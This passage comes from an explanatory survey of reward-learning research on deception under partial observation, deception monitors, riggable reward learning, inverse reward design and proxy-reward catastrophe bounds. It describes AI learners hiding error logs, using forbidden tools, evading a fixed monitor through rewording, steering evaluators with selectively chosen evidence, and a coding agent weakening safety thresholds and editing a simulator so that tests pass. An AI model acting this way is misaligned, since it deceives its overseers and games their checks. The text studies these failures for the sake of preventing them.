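The definition doesn't require the learner to intend anything. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, says in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP that a learner could arrive at such a policy by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind. He compares it to his childhood habit of sweeping dirt under the couch when his parents told him to clean the house.

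He had a second habit that also hurt his parents. He would go out of his way to carry the broom through the living room, in front of their television, so that they could see he was working. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimate but achieves less true value.

A short calculation shows why one of these problems has to appear. For any policy,

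$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Suppose training settles on a policy that is worse than $\pi^*$ but looks at least as good. The right-hand side is then larger for the trained policy than for $\pi^*$, so the trained policy must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than $\pi^*$. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

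Making the evaluator more suspicious may only replace one problem with the other. If CUDA installs successfully just 10 per cent of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which has a value of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, and an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure will value it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible has a true value of −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours the attempt even though stopping is better.

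Strategic rating doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose outcomes B and C look identical to the evaluator, A looks different, and C is the best of the three, but aiming for C occasionally produces A. If the evaluator rates B and C above A, the learner aims for B, because aiming for B never produces A. If the evaluator rates them below A, the learner aims for A. At best, the evaluator can rate all three equally, which gives the learner no reason to prefer any of them.

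### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

The ratings may still be informative to someone who knows what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rated it highly. A designer who knew about the mistake could conclude that people like grasping, and reward actual grasping.

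Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, using the evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the evaluator's values.

In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the designer can infer only an average of the values of those two outcomes from the ratings. Every rating would fit a reward function that gives an enormous value to successful installations with suppressed errors and a value to those without that is low enough to keep the average the same. A learner trained on that reward function would suppress errors, even though the designer had modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

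Nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every possible course of events in a realistic task. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features. Let the vector $f(s)$ record how strongly each feature is really present, let $b(o)$ record how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing $o$, and let $w$ record how much the evaluator likes each feature. Then

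$$G(s) = f(s)\cdot w, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = b(o)\cdot w$$

The designer collects ratings, uses the known beliefs $b(o)$ to solve for $w$, and then values any outcome by its real features $f(s)$.

For example, suppose a child called Alice cares about four features of a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories:

- The first has one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons, and she gives it −3.
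- The second has one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, and she gives it 1.
- The third has one unit each of scariness and moral lessons, and she gives it 0.
- The fourth has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, and she gives it 4.

The second and fourth ratings together imply that she values moral lessons at −1 and non-linear storytelling at 2. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story.

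More generally, two candidate value vectors $w$ and $w'$ explain the same ratings if $b(o)\cdot(w-w')=0$ for every observation. The ambiguity about values disappears exactly when any two candidates that fit the ratings also satisfy $f(s)\cdot(w-w')=0$ for every possible outcome, because they then agree about everything that can happen. If the designer knows nothing about $w$ in advance, this requires every possible $f(s)$ to be a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs $b(o)$. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. For instance, if the designer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the designer can leave out Alice's third story.

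The condition fails if the evaluator never notices some feature. Suppose a reviewer rates several programs and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The reviewer believes that none of the programs is vulnerable, so the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding one program whose vulnerability the reviewer does spot can determine which reward function is right, even if the reviewer still misses the first vulnerability. Mistakes by the evaluator are therefore acceptable, provided that the designer knows what they are.

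The designer needs to know both the evaluator's beliefs and the real features of each outcome, including which programs are vulnerable. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a different model of the evaluator, as long as it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity, the inferred values are correct. They suggest, but have not tested, building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that a linear map connects these to human concepts. According to the earlier work, when no ambiguity remains, slightly wrong assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs cause only slight errors in the inferred values.

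### Adding a monitor that sees the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second AI model that looks for what the evaluator missed. This *monitor* reads the complete record of the learner's actions and either accuses it of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the *verifier*, checks the monitor's statement and gives it a score $V$. The learner earns

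$$R_{\text{obs}}(o) - \kappa V$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}(o)$ is the reward based on the evaluator's partial view and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns $V$, which is $c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and $-c$ for anything else.

In equilibrium, the monitor responds as well as it can to every possible record, and the learner does as well as it can against that monitor. Every such equilibrium has an honest learner and an accurate monitor if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and the penalty exceeds, on average, what a dishonest learner gains from the evaluator's error. In the installation example, that gain is 1.5 and a hidden failure occurs half the time, so a penalty above 3 per hidden failure is enough.

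The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the error in its average score is always less than $c/2$ and the penalty remains large enough. For any record, a correct statement by the monitor should score at least $c$ higher than an incorrect one, so two errors of less than $c/2$ cannot reverse their order.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three small language models. In a role-playing task, the model had a hidden aim or had made a mistake, and a user asked about it. In a question-answering task, the model had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers. In a shopping task, it could take forbidden shortcuts. Ordinary reinforcement learning led all three models to use the forbidden tool on almost every question. The table compares the new method with the best result among the alternatives, including the model before training.

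| Model | Questions answered without the forbidden tool | Purchases completed without shortcuts | Deception in role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, best alternative | 21.3% | 17.2% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained monitor | 38.2% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, best alternative | 27.6% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained monitor | 46.8% | 79.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, best alternative | 37.6% | 80.5% | 18.1% |
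| Qwen3-8B, trained monitor | 47.4% | 85.9% | 7.2% |

The monitor has to keep learning, because when it stayed fixed, some learners first became more honest but then found wording that evaded it, and training reinforced that wording. A weaker monitor could still work if it also kept learning. One built on a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well against the learner Qwen3-8B as a monitor of the learner's size.

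The improvement was much smaller for the largest model than for the other two, especially in shopping, where a fixed monitor already did nearly as well. The verifiers also don't clearly meet the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues estimate the verifiers' errors at 0.18 to 0.49 times $c$, just inside the limit, but these figures come from average error rates, and the theorem concerns the worst case. Much of the verifiers' accuracy came from a simple check that the monitor's quotations occur in the record. Without this check, the verifier approved about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the learner went back to using the forbidden tool.

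Forbidden tools leave traces in the record, so a monitor that reads the whole record can find them. If the record lacks the relevant fact, the monitor has no advantage over the evaluator, and the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues is relevant again.

### Steering a reward-setter who is still learning what people want

The evaluator in the installation example knew what they wanted but was unsure what had happened. Now suppose that everyone can see what happens, but the reward-setter is unsure what is desirable. It gives equal probability to two desirability functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The learner can carry out one of two plans.

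| | Value under $u_1$ | Value under $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 2 |

The learner asks people what they want, and the reward-setter then pays it according to whichever function it has come to believe. If the inquiry is honest, the learner carries out plan 1 when $u_1$ is true and plan 2 when $u_2$ is true. Its reward and the true value are both

$$\tfrac12\times 10 + \tfrac12\times 2 = 6$$

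on average. But suppose the learner can steer the reward-setter to $u_1$ regardless of the truth, perhaps by asking a leading question. It then always carries out plan 1 and always earns 10. The true expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is what plan 1 would have achieved without any inquiry.

The incentive exists even if the learner succeeds only some of the time. If it can produce the wrong conclusion with probability $x$ whenever $u_2$ is true, its expected reward is $6+4x$ and the true expected value is $6-x$, so the learner gains 4 for every 1 that people lose.

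The learner prefers to steer even if steering wastes resources worth 3 under both desirability functions, because a reward of 7 is more than 6. Plan 1 with steering is worth 7 under $u_1$ and −3 under $u_2$, whereas without steering it would be worth 10 and 0, so the learner has chosen a worse option whichever function is true.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call this "sacrificing reward with certainty" and trace it to a property of the learning process. Let $h$ be the complete record of what the learner did and observed, and let $\rho(u\mid h)$ be the probability that the process finally gives to $u$. The learner is in effect paid according to the average function $\sum_u \rho(u\mid h)\,u$. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average,

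$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_u \rho(u\mid h)\,u$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. In the example, honest inquiry gives $\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2$ and steering gives $u_1$, so the process is riggable.

They prove that a learner in an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Conversely, in every riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned, without changing the process's structure, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

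A stronger property is that the process only discovers facts that were settled beforehand. Let $m$ be a full description of the environment, including what each person would answer if asked. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule $\eta(u\mid m)$ linking environments to desirability functions, such that

$$\rho(u\mid h) = \sum_m P(m\mid h)\,\eta(u\mid m)$$

The learner's actions may affect how much the reward-setter finds out about $m$, but they don't change which function goes with which environment.

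Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable because, whatever the learner does, its updated probabilities for the possible environments will on average equal its initial ones. The same is true of the probabilities of the desirability functions, which depend on the environment.

An unriggable process may still be influenceable. Suppose the learner can swap the answers, so that the reward-setter hears $u_2$ when $u_1$ is true and $u_1$ when $u_2$ is true. The reward-setter still ends up believing each function half the time, so the expected average function stays the same and the learner still earns 6 on average. But the learner now carries out plan 2 when $u_1$ is true and plan 1 when $u_2$ is true, so the true value is always 0. The learner has no reason to prefer either swapping the answers or leaving them alone, and would swap them if that earned it slightly more reward.

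Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the learner strictly prefers the swap. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Whether or not it does this, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a win by white. It reverses the reward because losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning.

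Another of their examples shows how easily an unriggable process can become riggable. A child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will accept the first answer. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent has an even chance of giving either answer. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. If the child finds out that the mother will say "banker", the process becomes riggable, because asking her makes banking certain while asking the father leaves the chances even.

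The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that learning processes that are unriggable but influenceable usually become riggable when the agent can gain extra information. An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all background information. A learner that knows more than the reward-setter is likely to have some of this information, so unriggability alone offers little protection.

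The converse partly holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, given a large enough set of environments to choose from. The construction can require odd reward functions. In the example of the parents, when both would say "banker", the matching reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The equivalence concerns the learner's behaviour, so it doesn't make the conclusions any more trustworthy.

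### Why a Bayesian reward-setter can still be steered

A careful reward-setter might seem immune to all this. Suppose it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and let $d$ be the evidence it will receive if the learner follows policy $\pi$. Its expected posterior probability for $u$ is

$$\sum_d p(d\mid\pi)\,p(u\mid d,\pi) = \sum_d p(u,d\mid\pi) = p(u)$$

The last step assumes that the learner's policy doesn't affect which desirability function is true. Under that assumption, the law of iterated expectations implies that the reward-setter cannot expect its beliefs to move in any particular direction.

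Such a reward-setter would not be misled if it knew that the learner would always produce evidence for $u_1$. It would learn nothing from that evidence, keep both probabilities at 0.5, and correctly value plan 1 at 5. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for the evaluator with a partial view. If the evaluator reasons perfectly, understands the environment and knows the learner's policy, average apparent value equals average true value. In the installation example, an evaluator who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors would recognize a silent log as a failure. Hiding errors would then have an apparent value of 3 instead of 4.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because evaluators do not know the precise policy.

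The calculation no longer protects a reward-setter that is wrong about the learner's policy. Suppose there are two independent surveys, each with a 0.8 probability of reporting the true desirability function. The learner sees both results but passes on only one, always choosing a result for $u_1$ if there is one. The reward-setter thinks the learner picks a survey at random, so its probability for $u_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when it sees a result for $u_1$ and falls to 0.2 when it sees a result for $u_2$.

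If the learner did pick at random, each result would be equally likely, and the average posterior would be 0.5. But at least one survey favours $u_1$ with probability 0.96 if $u_1$ is true and 0.36 if $u_2$ is true, or 0.66 overall. The average posterior is therefore

$$0.66\times 0.8 + 0.34\times 0.2 \approx 0.60$$

The learner has moved the reward-setter towards $u_1$ without falsifying anything.

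If the reward-setter knew how the learner chose, its probability for $u_1$ would rise only to about 0.73 after a result for $u_1$. It would fall to about 0.06 after a result for $u_2$, because that would mean both surveys favoured $u_2$. These posteriors again average 0.5 when weighted by the probability of each result.

Even then, the learner can steer the reward-setter's belief in a particular case. That average covers all the survey results that the reward-setter considers possible, but the learner knows which ones occurred, so its own forecast of the posterior can differ from $p(u)$. When the surveys disagree, for example, the learner can bring the reward-setter to 0.73 by passing on one result or to 0.06 by passing on the other. Seeing both would leave the reward-setter at 0.5. The reward-setter could demand to see both, but only if it knew that there were two.

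Training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction earns more reward, which makes the policy harder to know. A reward-setter whose beliefs about the learner were accurate at the start of training may be wrong about the learner that training produces. Unless the learner is built not to exploit false beliefs, the reward-setter has to update its beliefs as quickly as training changes the policy.

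### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximize the reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own. Their solution is to tell the agent to maximize the function that somebody *would have* written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing in the envelope then doesn't change which function the agent is supposed to maximize.

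Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and uses the conclusions that the original process would have reached under it:

$$\eta(u\mid m) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,m)\,\rho(u\mid h)$$

In the example with two plans, the default could be an honest inquiry. If the learner instead asked a leading question and carried out plan 1, its reward would still depend on what the honest inquiry would have found. It would expect a reward of 5 from doing this and 6 from inquiring honestly, so it would inquire honestly.

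They tested the idea with simple simulated agents that could walk to a father, to a mother who was farther away, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer determined the correct reward function. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent took the money without asking either. It expected a reward of 4.9 because it remained formally undecided between the careers, but it earned −0.1 by the correct function. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned an average of 2.45 by the correct function. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother and earned 5.0.

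In these simulations, the designers could specify exactly what counted as asking the mother. In the real world, they would have to define "asking" and "mother" in terms that the learner could not reinterpret, and the learner would need a good model of a conversation that never took place. An uninfluenceable process can also be a bad one, so a poor default would remain in place. For example, a process that ignores everyone is uninfluenceable, and so is one that always adopts the opposite of what the mother would say.

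The proposal also conflicts with the wish to correct a learner after switching it on. If the process is strictly uninfluenceable, designers who realize a week later that they should have asked the father have no way to tell the learner. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can influence the modifications. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

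## Treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant

Like ratings, hand-written reward functions reveal more about what people want when we account for what the people who produced them believed. A designer usually checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but may never have thought about others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a learner should treat the written reward as evidence of the designer's aim rather than as the aim itself.

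In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. She leaves out lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that took her reward literally would drive through lava if that were the shortest route. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free maps, so her reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

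### From a written reward to a posterior

Let $\tilde w$ be the written reward, $\tilde M$ the training environment the designer had in mind, and $w$ a candidate for the true aim. Each $w$ is a list of weights on features of what happens, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$. The probability that a designer with aim $w$ would write $\tilde w$ is then

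$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{w'}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_{w'})$$

The sum covers every reward $w'$ that the designer could have written, and $\phi_{w'}$ describes the behaviour it would have produced. The better a reward's behaviour in training serves the true aim, the more likely the designer is to write it. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's reliability: at 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

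$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for each dirt cell, either 1 or 3 for each grass cell, and either 0 or 10 for each lava cell. At first the robot considers the two grass penalties equally likely and gives the lava penalty of 10 a probability of 0.2. Alice's training map has one route across four dirt cells and another across two grass cells. She writes a reward that penalizes grass by 3 and lava by 0, so the robot takes the dirt route. She could have written any of the four combinations of grass and lava penalties, two of which lead to that route.

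If the true reward for grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6. With $\beta=1$, the probability that Alice writes her reward is $e^{-4}/(2e^{-4}+2e^{-6})\approx0.44$. If the true reward for grass is −1, the grass route is worth −2 and the probability is 0.06.

| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
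| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The learner's probability that grass has a penalty of 3 is now 0.88, but its probability that lava is harmful is still 0.2, even though Alice's reward includes no penalty for lava.

The evidence about grass comes entirely from $Z(w)$. The dirt route costs 4 whatever the cost of grass, so the numerator is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how good Alice's alternatives were. $Z(w)$ is also the hard part to compute. A realistic designer could write a vast number of rewards, and finding $\phi_{w'}$ for each one means working out how the robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of the possible rewards. In the other, the robot infers the aim as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour in training.

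### Planning for the worst plausible aim

Suppose the robot must choose between a direct route across two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour across six dirt cells. Alice's written reward is −2 for the direct route and −6 for the detour. Averaging over the posterior adds an expected penalty of 2 for the lava, which lowers the direct route to −4, so the robot still drives through the lava. Planning by the average is the same as planning with a single average reward, and it does not account for how uncertain the robot is.

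Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *worst-case choice* instead, which means choosing what does best under the least favourable hypothesis still considered possible. They draw a set of candidate aims $w_i$ from the posterior and pick the course of action $\xi$ that solves

$$\max_\xi\;\min_i\;\big(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)-c_i\big)$$

In the worst case the direct route is worth −12, so the robot takes the detour.

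The constants $c_i$ give the candidates a common reference point. Suppose one candidate assigns 2 to route A and 1 to route B, while another assigns −10 to A and 0 to B. Route B has the better worst case, so it is chosen. Adding 100 to both of the second candidate's values doesn't change which route it ranks higher, but the worst case for each route now comes from the first candidate, so the choice switches to A. The researchers compared three reference points, and the average set of features in the training environment worked best. They suspect that this depended on how similar their training and test maps were.

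They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was safer than taking it once for the whole journey. A sample of candidate reward functions may contain one that penalises lava and another that penalises some other strange terrain, but none that penalises both. Using the lowest candidate reward at each step accounts for both dangers.

The drawback is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. If the unknown cell had an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10, the direct route would be worth 4 on average, but the robot would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot avoiding a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

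### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map was 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The measure was how often the robot entered at least one lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector, but nothing in training determined how much weight to give it. Another version simulated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava produced target-like readings on one sensor and grass-like readings on the other, so a robot that relied on the first would head for the lava. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

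The harder versions had no lava detector, and each terrain instead produced 50 noisy measurements. The simulated designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of these terrains. The method again kept the robot away from lava. It did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, and then rewarded the labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which also hurt the performance of the robot that took the reward literally.

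These are early results from small simulations. The researchers report the lava rates only in bar charts, and no human wrote any of the rewards. The method also had to solve a planning problem repeatedly during inference.

Later work uses parts of this idea. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the written one, and improves worst-case results in five environments modelled on real problems. The method needs an assumption about the correlation instead of a posterior. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has language models write the reward code and uses uncertainty measures to find and refine its ambiguous parts. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for checking and refining the objectives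 of language models themselves.

### Choosing the training environments

A reward-setter who expects lava could add it to the training maps. Suppose Alice writes a separate reward for a second map, where the robot has the same choice between the lava shortcut and the detour. If her reward leads the robot to take the detour, the probability that lava is harmful rises from 0.2 to 0.93.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, develop this into a method. The designer writes one reward $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$, and the learner multiplies the likelihoods:

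$$P(w\mid\tilde w_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

The researchers tested the method with 30 people who set rewards for five grid maps and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was 69.8 per cent smaller. Treating the single reward as evidence also improved the results, but the separate rewards still did better. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies measured how well people could express a known goal, not whether they could work out what they wanted.

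Ratner and colleagues also studied which environments are most useful. When fewer rewards produce the right path on a map, the designer's task is harder but the answer is more informative. In a study with 80 people, these harder maps led to better behaviour later. Writing separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains, so that the designer could ignore some trade-offs. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, separate rewards still led to better behaviour, but the time saved was no longer statistically significant.

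The posterior also shows when a sloppy reward does no harm. On Alice's first map, any penalty above 2 for grass leads to the dirt route, so the learner would draw the same conclusion whether she wrote 2.5 or 30. On her second map, which has no grass, she could write any value for it. But a learner that took a penalty of 30 literally would cross 20 dirt cells to avoid a single cell of grass.

A reward that works shows only which behaviour is best, so even a good set of maps leaves some questions open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward penalises price and stops, and the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The program could then ask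 her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is what she wants most, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

Learning which of four possible rewards is best distinguishes at most four cases, while comparing them in pairs can distinguish all 24 orderings. Mindermann and colleagues choose the questions whose answers they expect to reveal the most about the true aim. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions with small random sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing the questions carefully improved the results further.

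### Where the interpretation can fail

Suppose Alice overlooks the lava on her second map, and her reward sends the robot through it. The learner assumes she would have noticed the lava, so its probability that lava is harmful falls from 0.2 to about 0.0006. The same happens if her map contained no lava but the learner wrongly assumes it did. A sample of candidate aims would then probably include none that penalises lava, so even worst-case planning would not keep the robot out of it.

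Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the error less severe, since the probability falls only to 0.13. But if Alice notices the lava and writes a reward that avoids it, the probability rises only to 0.29 instead of 0.93. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats mistakes as independent and that designers may make systematic ones.

According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error. This can produce a reward that works in training, because the designer keeps adjusting it until the robot behaves well. But if the behaviour only looks good, as when an assistant hides its error messages, the learner would take the designer's failure to notice as approval.

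The list of features may also be wrong. The posterior can give no probability to an aim that the list cannot express. If the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, for example, there might be no weighting of the three colours that matched what Alice wants. Shi and Knox suggest asking repeatedly why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and then finding a way to measure the answer. Their method then removes redundant measurements and narrows down the weights by asking people to compare outcomes. The method still depends on somebody thinking of every important objective.

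Finally, the learner has to accept this interpretation of its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alice's written reward would teach it to cross the lava wherever that paid. One solution is to build a learner that treats rewards as signs of what people want, as in *assistance games*. Alternatively, the reward-setter can do the inference itself and pay the learner

$$r(s)=\min_i\big(w_i\cdot\phi(s)-c_i\big)$$

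for each state $s$ it passes through. A learner that simply maximizes this reward will avoid lava without any theory of what Alice meant. (Penalties for disagreement among reward models have a similar purpose.) But the reward-setter has then turned its uncertainty back into a fixed reward function, which may have errors of its own.

### How much information a fixed reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's aims a fixed reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator so the code still passes. Designers could fix this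 reward once they saw the problem, but there may be too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

In the model, the true reward $r^*(o)$ gives each outcome $o$ a value between −1 and 1. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, and supplies a *proxy reward* $\hat r(o)$, which stands in for desirability but can differ from it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

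They compare the result with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best that a capable agent can achieve by maximizing a reward unrelated to the true one. This may be far lower than $V_0$, because a superintelligent robot with a random reward might rearrange the world to match a random pattern. An outcome counts as catastrophic if the average true value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

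The main theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The last factor measures the difference between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one that lands heads with probability $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$.

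To see why the bound is so large, suppose only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer cannot know which. The agent will on average go about a million places down the proxy's ranking before it finds an outcome it can bring about, so the designer has to make sure outcomes are mostly safe a long way down. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the last factor is about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits.

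That is only half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But an outcome for the coding agent is a complete history of prompts, data and logs, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is proved, but these estimates are informal, and the conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on them.

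The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that all have the same value. The first factor then depends on how easily the agent can reach some member of a group. If the agent could almost always reach a member of some group, that factor would fall to about 1. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument is less convincing for broad groups, such as all the ways the grid could keep running much as it does today.

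Treating the proxy as evidence doesn't avoid the bound. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent does at least as well if it replaces $\hat r$ with the posterior average $\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\hat r]$, but this average contains no information that wasn't already in $\hat r$. The bound also covers the worst-case reward $r(s)$, summed over a complete history, if the reward-setter fixes that reward before knowing the new environment. Caution may still improve the outcome, but it can't make up for missing information. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that compares policies by their worst expected value, so it gives no reason to think such an agent safe or unsafe.

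Limiting how hard the agent optimizes can help. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes $\lambda$ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. They prove, under a mild condition, that some proxy and some $\lambda$ lead to a better result than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that for language models, under fairly general conditions, stronger optimization of a proxy either always helps, always hurts, or changes from one to the other at a single point. The proof by Marklund and colleagues doesn't identify which $\lambda$ to use, and limiting optimization also reduces how much good a capable agent can do.

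The theorem doesn't apply if the designer keeps updating the reward while the agent acts. The designer could then correct mistakes as they appear, and the agent could ask about outcomes whose value it doesn't know, as the flight program did. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe. With continuing updates, the agent could also influence what the designer concludes, for instance by choosing which questions to ask.

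## A learner that treats rewards as signs of the evaluator's beliefs and goals

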